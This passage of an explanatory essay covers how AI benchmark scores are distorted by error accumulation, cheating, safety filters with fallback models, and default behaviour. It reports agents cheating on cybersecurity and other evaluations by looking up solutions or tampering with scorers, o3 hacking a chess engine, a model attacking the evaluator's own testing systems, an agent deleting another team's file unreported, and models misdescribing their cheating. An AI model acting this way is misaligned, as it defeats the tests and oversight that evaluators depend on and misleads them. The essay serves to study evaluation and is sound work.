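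Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed the need for planning. They gave two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for which disk to move at each step of a ten-disk puzzle, and numbered the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased. Their explanation is that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier parts of a text affect the next output. A model completes the task if the total error stays below a threshold:

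accuracy = P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²)

Each E is a random error with an average of zero, and its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task. q is the number of directions in which the output might plausibly go wrong, and τ (tau) is the threshold. Under this formula, accuracy is near 100% for short tasks and falls steeply as tasks get longer.

The formula matched the results for the Tower of Hanoi and most of seven other tasks, and fitted them better than the simple multiplication in the table. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model use a fixed method.

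Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, and found that they were more likely to make mistakes when their context already contained mistakes they had made. Larger models had the same problem, but extended thinking reduced it.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude instead that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, not the length of the answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed when the puzzle had about eight or more disks. But shorter requests don't reduce the total number of moves the model must get right, so accumulated errors could also explain the failures.

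Their experiment had no way to correct mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) added one. It made a separate request for each move, repeated the request until one answer was far enough ahead of the others, and discarded responses that looked unreliable. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The models could clearly choose the right move, but the complete solution also depended on the software that organized the requests and counted the answers.

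### Part of the ability or a demand of the test

Whether writing out hundreds of moves is the ability being tested depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that a model can't work out how to solve the puzzle, the long list is a task demand, and a poor score is weak evidence. The experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues supplied the method counts against that claim. If a model fails at the same point even when given the method, it can't be failing because it doesn't know the method.

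If the claim is that a model can't carry out hundreds of exact steps in text without help, then writing out the steps is the ability being tested. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. This is a fair defence of banning tools, but one slip in a thousand lines of correct working doesn't show that a student doesn't understand integration. Marking the whole list right or wrong gives her the same mark as a student who didn't know how to begin.

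A better test would record where and how the model first goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and asks for each move and the resulting position, so an evaluator can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the disks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) also supplies the whole procedure, but asks for a single number at the end. The model could get that number right without following the steps if a shortcut gives the same result.

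*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on problems that require a long chain of exact steps. The models got about 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code. The result with code matters more for most practical purposes, since a model can usually write a program for a long calculation at work. The result without tools still matters for procedures that nobody can fully turn into a program because each step requires some judgement, such as checking a long contract clause by clause.

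Newer models can solve harder versions of some puzzles without tools, but not of all puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at several levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse. GPT-5 Pro collapsed at that level, although it did best on logic problems and on a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers.

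In that study, "collapse" means a model produced no complete, readable solution within its budget, while a readable solution with an illegal move counts as an ordinary failure. GPT-5 Pro's result on the Tower of Hanoi might therefore reflect an unfinished list or a formatting error rather than a wrong move. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the level at which the two earlier models failed is a poor guide to how far the best current models would get.

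## Passing a test by breaking its rules

Breaking the rules of a test can also raise a model's score. If a model ignores the ban on web searches and finds the answer to the pencil problem online, readers will take its score as a sign that it can do arithmetic. The risk is greatest with agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent that can browse the web and run programs has more ways to get an answer, including more that break the rules.

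### Banned shortcuts, unforeseen shortcuts and remembered answers

The model might search despite a ban, search because nobody thought to ban it, or repeat an answer it saw with the problem during training. The score overstates the model's arithmetic ability in all three cases, but the model violates the protocol only in the first.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found unforeseen shortcuts in its own records. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix bugs that developers have already fixed. CAISI had given the agents internet access to install the software they needed, and OpenAI's o3 twice used it to look up a later version of the code. In another test, agents had to attack a server through a particular flaw. Several instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the scorer accepted that.

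Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count all of this as cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. CAISI's *Background* to these findings adds that the evaluator's intent determines whether a measurement is valid, regardless of what the model understood. It also says loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't. Other evaluators count as cheating only actions that are out of scope or against the rules. The broad definition is better for estimating competence, and the narrow one is better for judging compliance.

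New questions prevent a model from reciting remembered answers. Recitation involves no suspicious action that a reviewer could spot, and cutting off the internet doesn't prevent it. However, new questions don't stop a model from looking up a solution published since its training.

### How often models cheat

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its cybersecurity tests. It covers tasks in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, while staying within a defined scope and set of rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run and marked any run that went outside the scope or rules.

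All five models tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for each model over 475 runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, since the reviewing model may have missed some cases. They include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. (AISI's staff also check transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and they know of no undetected cheating in the scores they have published.)

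AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. METR (2025), an independent organization that tests AI models, had concluded from its own tests that models know people don't want such behaviour. Each explanation may be right for some runs. In some AISI runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding. In many others, the model didn't discuss the cheating in its reasoning.

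*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate, based on running 22 models on 23 flag-finding challenges from Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions. Competitors have published solutions to many such challenges online. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, whereas CAISI found them in 0.3% of its Cybench records.

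Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents web-search tools and counted a search for a challenge's solution as cheating, even though no rule in this condition forbade it. They identified these searches by their wording, whether or not the agent found a solution, so the agents may have solved some of the challenges counted as cheating on their own. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how to avoid this by separately flagging cheating that directly produced the pass.

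The security company Gray Swan launched the widest comparison of recent models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting the deletion.

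Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan's scenarios differ too much from AISI's for a comparison of their rates to show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

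With a spread this wide, a loophole can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two models would each solve half of a benchmark's tasks honestly, and every task has a loophole that always works. If a model uses it on a share r of the tasks, chosen at random, its score is

score = r + (1 − r) × 0.5

A model that cheats at Astra's rate would score 50.4%, and one that cheats at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate would score 81.4%.

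A model's cheating rate can also change with its circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A cheating rate therefore describes a propensity and could be very different in a test with other instructions or incentives.

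### Four ways to score the same runs

An evaluator who has found the cheating must still decide how to score it. Let s be the share of runs that pass honestly, c the share that pass with cheating, and f the share in which the model cheats and fails anyway. The score is s + c if cheated passes count as successes and s if they count as failures. If the evaluator excludes every run with cheating, it is

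s ÷ (1 − c − f)

The evaluator can also rerun the test with a clearer rule. Kouremetis and colleagues did this by telling the models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or its solution online or in the test's own files. The choice made a large difference to their results for two Anthropic models.

| Treatment of cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
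| Cheated passes count as successes | 19 of 23 (83%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Cheated passes count as failures | 8 of 23 (35%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Runs with cheating excluded | 8 of 8 (100%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| New run with a clear rule, honest passes only | 20 of 23 (87%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |

Opus scores higher than Sonnet unless cheated passes count as failures. Sonnet's lead of two challenges in that case could easily be chance, because Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four. Opus's lead of eleven after the rule change is much less likely to be chance.

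Counting cheated passes as failures makes sense for measuring how often the model passes honestly under these conditions. Using the same count to estimate competence assumes that the model would have failed every challenge on which it cheated, which is wrong for Opus. In the first run, Opus passed eight challenges honestly and cheated or tried to on the other 15. Under the clear rule it passed 20 honestly, which must include at least 12 of the 15 challenges on which it had cheated or tried to.

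Someone who counts cheated passes as successes assumes the opposite, that the model could also have passed honestly. This gives a good estimate for Opus here, but nobody could have known that from the first run. For a model that can only copy answers, the estimate would be far too high.

As with the items Model C declined, excluding the runs is justified only if the remaining tasks are about as hard for the model as the excluded ones. Opus's 100% comes from just eight challenges, which may have been the easiest.

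The rerun gives the best evidence of the four if the new rule affects only the cheating, which isn't guaranteed. Kouremetis and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Opus stopped cheating, but it solved only 14 challenges, six fewer than with the milder rule. The threat may also have discouraged some legitimate steps, but one run per challenge isn't enough to tell.

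Across all the models, attempts to cheat fell from 33.0% of runs to 18.6% with the milder rule and 8.5% with the sterner one. Honest passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% and 34.4%, respectively. Eight models still passed at least once by cheating under the sterner rule, so a rerun also needs checking. Closing the loophole, for instance by cutting off internet access, is more reliable, but it can also remove legitimate help such as software documentation.

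### An estimate of 11 hours or 270

The same choice had a much larger effect on METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

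METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to find suspicious runs, and several people review each run before METR changes its score. The cheating rate METR detected for Sol was the highest of any public model it had tested in the same harness, so METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
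| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under METR's usual rule and far above it under either of the others.

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few very long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 are 16 hours or longer. If a model appears to pass most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%, and the curve may not cross that level until far beyond the tasks that METR can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

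METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best other models of its time. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect how often models cheat, which is a good reason to rerun the tests with clearer rules.

Another problem with the 270-hour figure is that METR times people who are solving the task as intended. A shortcut to the answer might take a few minutes on a three-day task, so a model that finds it hasn't shown that it can do three days' work.

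### What a cheating run is evidence of

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they had no realistic chance of beating fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the software running the game in 88% of its runs and won only by hacking.

On one reading, a win by hacking is not evidence of how well the model plays chess. Harding and Sharadin's check supports this reading. A model that copies its answer from a file will give the same answer when the numbers in the question change, so it isn't attempting the sum.

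On the other reading, o3 showed that it could find and use a weakness in the software around the game, which may matter more than chess skill to someone worried about computer security. In a similar case, AISI's most striking, staff had accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around it. It ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run doesn't measure the intended skill, since no model could have solved the task, but it may be better evidence than a normal pass of what the model might attempt against a real network.

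The two readings are compatible because a cheating run may not count as evidence about the intended task but still be worth recording as evidence about another one. But cheating often takes little skill. In the first condition of the Cybench study, 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved searching the web, and finding a published solution shows much less about a model's ability to hack than breaking into a testing system would.

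## Refusals, safety filters and substitute models

A model can also fail to answer a benchmark item because it refused the request or the software around it blocked it. Sometimes a different model then writes the answer. AI companies use these safeguards to keep their strongest models from helping with dangerous work, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An evaluator who overlooks them may conclude that a model is bad at biology when a filter blocked the biology questions, or credit the model with answers that an older one wrote.

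### What an evaluator can see

A model may decline a request because of its training. A safety filter, a smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs and outputs, can also block a request that the main model would have answered. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers. Some services then send the blocked request to a fallback model, usually a weaker one. A company could also let the main model answer but secretly make the answer worse.

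| What happens | What the evaluator can observe |
|---|---|
| The model declines | A reply that declines to help |
| A filter blocks the request | A notice of refusal, often with a reason, and little or no output |
| Another model answers | A normal answer, with the other model's name in the response or a log |
| The company secretly weakens the answer | A normal answer and no notice |

When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it returns an ordinary response rather than an error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response gives "refusal" as the stop reason and has a category field, which can name a subject such as cybersecurity or biology or be blank. The model's own refusals can have the same stop reason, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), so the category is the best clue to whether a filter was responsible.

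All this is easy to miss in an automated test. By default, UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, sends a refused item to the scorer, which typically gives it zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this zero is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The evaluator can set Inspect to report each refusal as an error, or turn on fallback and have Inspect record which model answered.

Even a visible fallback can be hard to trace. The response contains a marker where one model takes over from another, but for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute. These responses have no marker because no model declined the request, so the evaluator has to check the model's name and the usage record to see which model answered.

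An answer format can also trigger a filter. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in JSON output among the common causes. The filter could therefore block items in a benchmark that requires such a field, even if the questions are harmless. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so those items would probably score zero.

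### The filters on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions, which made these problems much more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners without some of the safeguards, and released Fable 5 to the public with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs.

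In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notified the user. Programmers using the API, which lets other software use the model, got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback to another model.

Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

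According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations, so evaluators triggered the filters more often. The filters probably caused most of these refusals, since the model itself rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests.

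*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the evaluators' complaints. They couldn't readily tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, didn't show in its answers that the model had been switched, so they had to search separate logs. Anthropic also insisted on keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, which led some evaluators to withhold their private questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation. It requires every company whose models it tests to agree to keep none of the data, because a leaked question could end up being used to train a model.

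### The hidden safeguard

The safeguard for work on frontier AI originally worked differently. The first version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that this safeguard would be invisible to users and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

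Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that wouldn't have stopped people willing to break them.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the restriction, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. It argued that a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which would let Anthropic release the model quickly and block very few harmless requests.

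*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers reacted angrily within hours. Their main complaint was that users could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the policy conflicted with Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution tells Claude to be open about any way it is not helping fully.

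Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

The visible version is still much better for an evaluator, because a lower score caused by the hidden safeguard would have looked just like a lack of competence. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic offers little reassurance, since a benchmark on training large models could consist almost entirely of the affected requests. An outsider would have needed an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison to detect the reduction. The effect on a score is the same as that of sandbagging, but the company, rather than the model, causes the poor performance.

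### Three evaluators, three scoring rules

Evaluators who could see the refusals still had to choose how to count them.

| Test of Fable 5 | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | All answers, including those from Opus 4.8 | 64.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | All answers, including those from Opus 4.8 | 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Refusals count as failures | 55.56% |
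| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks that went to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | All tasks | 22.0% |

Fable 5 ranked first in the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 took over from it on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, so 64.9 is the score of the two models together.

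This kind of mixing can also hide part of the difference between the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, over 7 points more than Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. Opus 4.8 should do about equally well on those questions in both runs, so Fable 5's lead must come from the other 91%, where it was nearly 8 points or more.

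Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, also used fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, the difficult science questions, among the benchmarks most affected. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, but its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

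The difference between the two GPQA scores, 37.6 points, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because only another 6.8% of the questions had wrong answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, and its score of 55.56% is almost entirely a result of the filter.

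*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks. Its evaluators separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those on which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. Overall, it came second to GPT-5.5, with 22.0% against 24.0%.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, as the evaluators said, the weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% would be 21.0%. The published overall score of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. The evaluators may have used different tasks or weights for each figure, so a gap of one or two points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

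### How wide the range of possible scores is

None of these rules reveals how Fable 5 would have done on the refused items. If a is the share of all items that a model gets right by itself, and r is the share it refuses or passes to another model, then

a ≤ accuracy without refusals ≤ a + r

As with the items Model C declined, the lower limit assumes the model would have failed every missing item, and the upper limit assumes it would have answered them all correctly. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the lower limit is 55.6% and the upper limit is between 93.2% and 100%.

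Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail about the next version, released on September 1. It reports the number of tasks on which another model helped; the substitutes were Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping computer systems running, and Terminal-Bench tests work on a computer's command line.

| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
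|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks with help from a substitute | 195 | 23 |
| Score with substitutes | 22.90% | 85.02% |
| Score if substitute-assisted tasks count as failures | 10.69% | 79.03% |
| Score on the remaining tasks alone | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible range without the filter | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. On SRE Bench, 10.69% of 262 tasks is 28, so Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 41.8%. If it had also passed the other 195, it would have scored 85.1%. The filter makes SRE Bench almost useless for judging the model's competence, but the range on Terminal-Bench is narrow enough to be informative.

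An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the stronger model would have passed at least as many of the missing tasks as its substitutes did. The lower limit then rises to the score with substitutes, which leaves 85.0% to 87.6% on Terminal-Bench but still 22.9% to 85.1% on SRE Bench. The assumption is reasonable for Fable and Opus, though nobody can check it without access to the unfiltered model. (There don't seem to be published figures of this kind for Fable 5.2, the next version.)

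### Why the missing items are not a random sample

Filters choose items by subject, and subjects differ in difficulty.

LatchBio, a company that makes software and benchmarks for biology, recorded what Fable 5.1 refused in 10,552 runs. The model nearly always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity. It also refused much of the work on interpreting human genomes, where the danger is less obvious. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write routine analysis code. A score based only on the tasks it didn't refuse would mostly measure its ability in areas of biology other than pathogens and human genomes.

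Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one of LatchBio's benchmarks. Depending on how it would have done on the other 93, its score could fall anywhere in a 93-point range. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly measure the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and described examples of better reasoning instead.

The two versions of the June model allow a more direct check. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, as Digital Applied (2026) reports from the system card. If those runs had been a random sample, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 would have scored

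0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. If Fable 5 passed 88.0% of the runs it finished alone, about 70% of the interrupted runs passed, well below the usual rate of either model. The blocked tasks may have been harder, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it had to continue another model's unfinished work. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

### A filter's effect depends on the harness and the date

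LatchBio found that how often Fable 5.1 refused depended on the harness, the software around the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, it refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Pi produced more refusals on every benchmark LatchBio tried. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code, except on biosecurity tests, so neither harness minimizes refusals for every model.

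One likely reason is that the filters check more than the question. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the filter on Opus 5 examines everything the model reads, including files, search results and tool output. If Fable 5.1's filter does the same, a harness that shows the model more raw data gives the filter more chances to block something. LatchBio's records fit this explanation. On its ordinary biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands, and in 40% of these interrupted runs the model had opened a particular type of data file. Evaluators who choose a harness to get a model's best performance should therefore count refusals in each harness.

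Filters also change after release. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both versions of the model after a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic said would block harmless programming requests more often.

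Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after its return. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, Fable 5 fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in finding faults from a system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on the other part, integration, fell by only 2 points. Fable 5's score on a benchmark of other professional work hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%.

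Mercor attributes the loss to the new filter. That is the most likely explanation, because the loss was concentrated in the kind of work Anthropic had warned about. But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks went to Opus 4.8, which would have been a simple way to confirm it.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute for biology. Scores from June, July and August could therefore come from different products with the same name. Artificial Analysis's fallback rates are also hard to compare, because its 8% for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, whereas in September it reported that substitutes produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output, measured in pieces of text. Its June and September scores aren't comparable either. Fable 5 has 64.9 in the June list and 62 in the September list,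 so Fable 5.1's September score of 66 is a gain of about 4 points, not 1.

### Which score a buyer needs and which a risk assessor needs

For a buyer, the best guide to how often a product will do the job is its score on tasks like the buyer's own, with the fallback settings the buyer will use. A company that leaves fallback off should count refusals as failures, because its users will get no answer. An average over many subjects can badly mislead a buyer. The choice of rule for handling refusals moved Fable 5's score by 0.2 points on the Vals Index but by nearly 38 on GPQA Diamond, so a law firm could ignore the choice, but it would matter a lot to a chemistry laboratory.

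A risk assessor estimating how much harm someone could do with a model has to consider people who steal the weights or get past the filters. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters passed most of the work to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher on tests such as writing code to exploit software flaws. Fable 5's result is good evidence that the filters worked in those tests, but using it to estimate what the weights can do would be a serious mistake.

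A risk assessor who counts refusals as failures underestimates what the model can do on the most dangerous tasks, and leaving out the refused items removes the most relevant part of the test. The assessor needs a score from the unfiltered model and a separate test of how hard the filters are to bypass. Voudouris and colleagues make the same distinction between a glass and the box that protects it.

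Switching off the filters may not be enough, because the model can still decline on its own. For many of its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Even this version considered refusing or doing less than its best on a small fraction of the tasks. It was also an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the finished Mythos 5's. Anthropic expected the two to be about equally capable and thought the remaining reluctance did not affect its conclusions, but an outside evaluator would want to check both points.

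### What outside evaluators would need

Some outsiders already have better access than the public. Anthropic gives selected external evaluators versions of its models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. In June it promised chosen government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, and asks how to make the results useful.

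The companies that publish most of the independent scores could test only the public version, not Mythos 5. To separate the effects of the model from those of its filters, they would need to run the same tasks, in the same harness, on both the filtered and the unfiltered model. For tests of dangerous skills, they would also need a helpful-only version, preferably made from the final model.

Evaluators would also need better records, including which model wrote each part of an answer and whether the company altered the prompt or the model in any other way. A date or version number for the filters would let them tell a change in the filters from a change in the model. Evaluators with private questions would need the company to promise not to keep the questions.

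*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without filters describes a model the public can't use. This is a fair warning to buyers, but it doesn't apply to risk assessors, who want to know about the model behind the filters. A stronger objection is that each additional person with access to an unfiltered model adds a possible route to misuse. A company could limit this risk by running an outside evaluator's tasks on its own computers and returning the scores, though the evaluator would then have to trust the company with the tasks and the results. For harmless tasks, the company could publish scores with and without filters, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench.

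## What a model tends to do when nobody asks for its best

Even with every filter switched off, a model's score depends on its default behavior as well as its capability. Buyers need to know about default behavior because most users will never spend much time improving their prompts. But it is at least as hard to measure as capability, because the evaluator has to decide what counts as ordinary conditions and the model may behave differently once it detects that it is being tested.

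### A default belongs to a setting

Suppose a model given the pencil problem asks about leftover pencils in 30 of 100 runs in a chat app, but in only 2 of 100 runs in a programming tool. Each figure is the model's default only for that product. The app and the tool add different system prompts, which are standing instructions that users don't normally see. They may also use different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. Their harnesses give the model different tools and rules about when to stop.

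An evaluator therefore has to fix all of these before counting anything, along with the model version, the randomness of its output and any fallback. Leaving the system prompt blank is also a choice, and few products do it. Some tests deliberately depart from ordinary settings. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside tests of its models' hacking skills use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, so their results are weak evidence of default behavior.

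How often a model does something also depends on the mix of requests. If it asks for clarification on 40% of vague requests and 2% of clear ones, its overall rate is 5.8% when a tenth of the requests are vague and 21% when half are. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an unfinished guide from 2024, suggests weighting each scenario by how likely it is to occur, and recommends separate figures for different conditions if the model's behaviour varies a lot between scenarios.

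### Guessing and abstaining

Whether a model tends to guess or admit that it doesn't know an answer affects almost every test of knowledge. Two imaginary models, H and J, know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. Model H guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, while Model J says it doesn't know.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per mistake |
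|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
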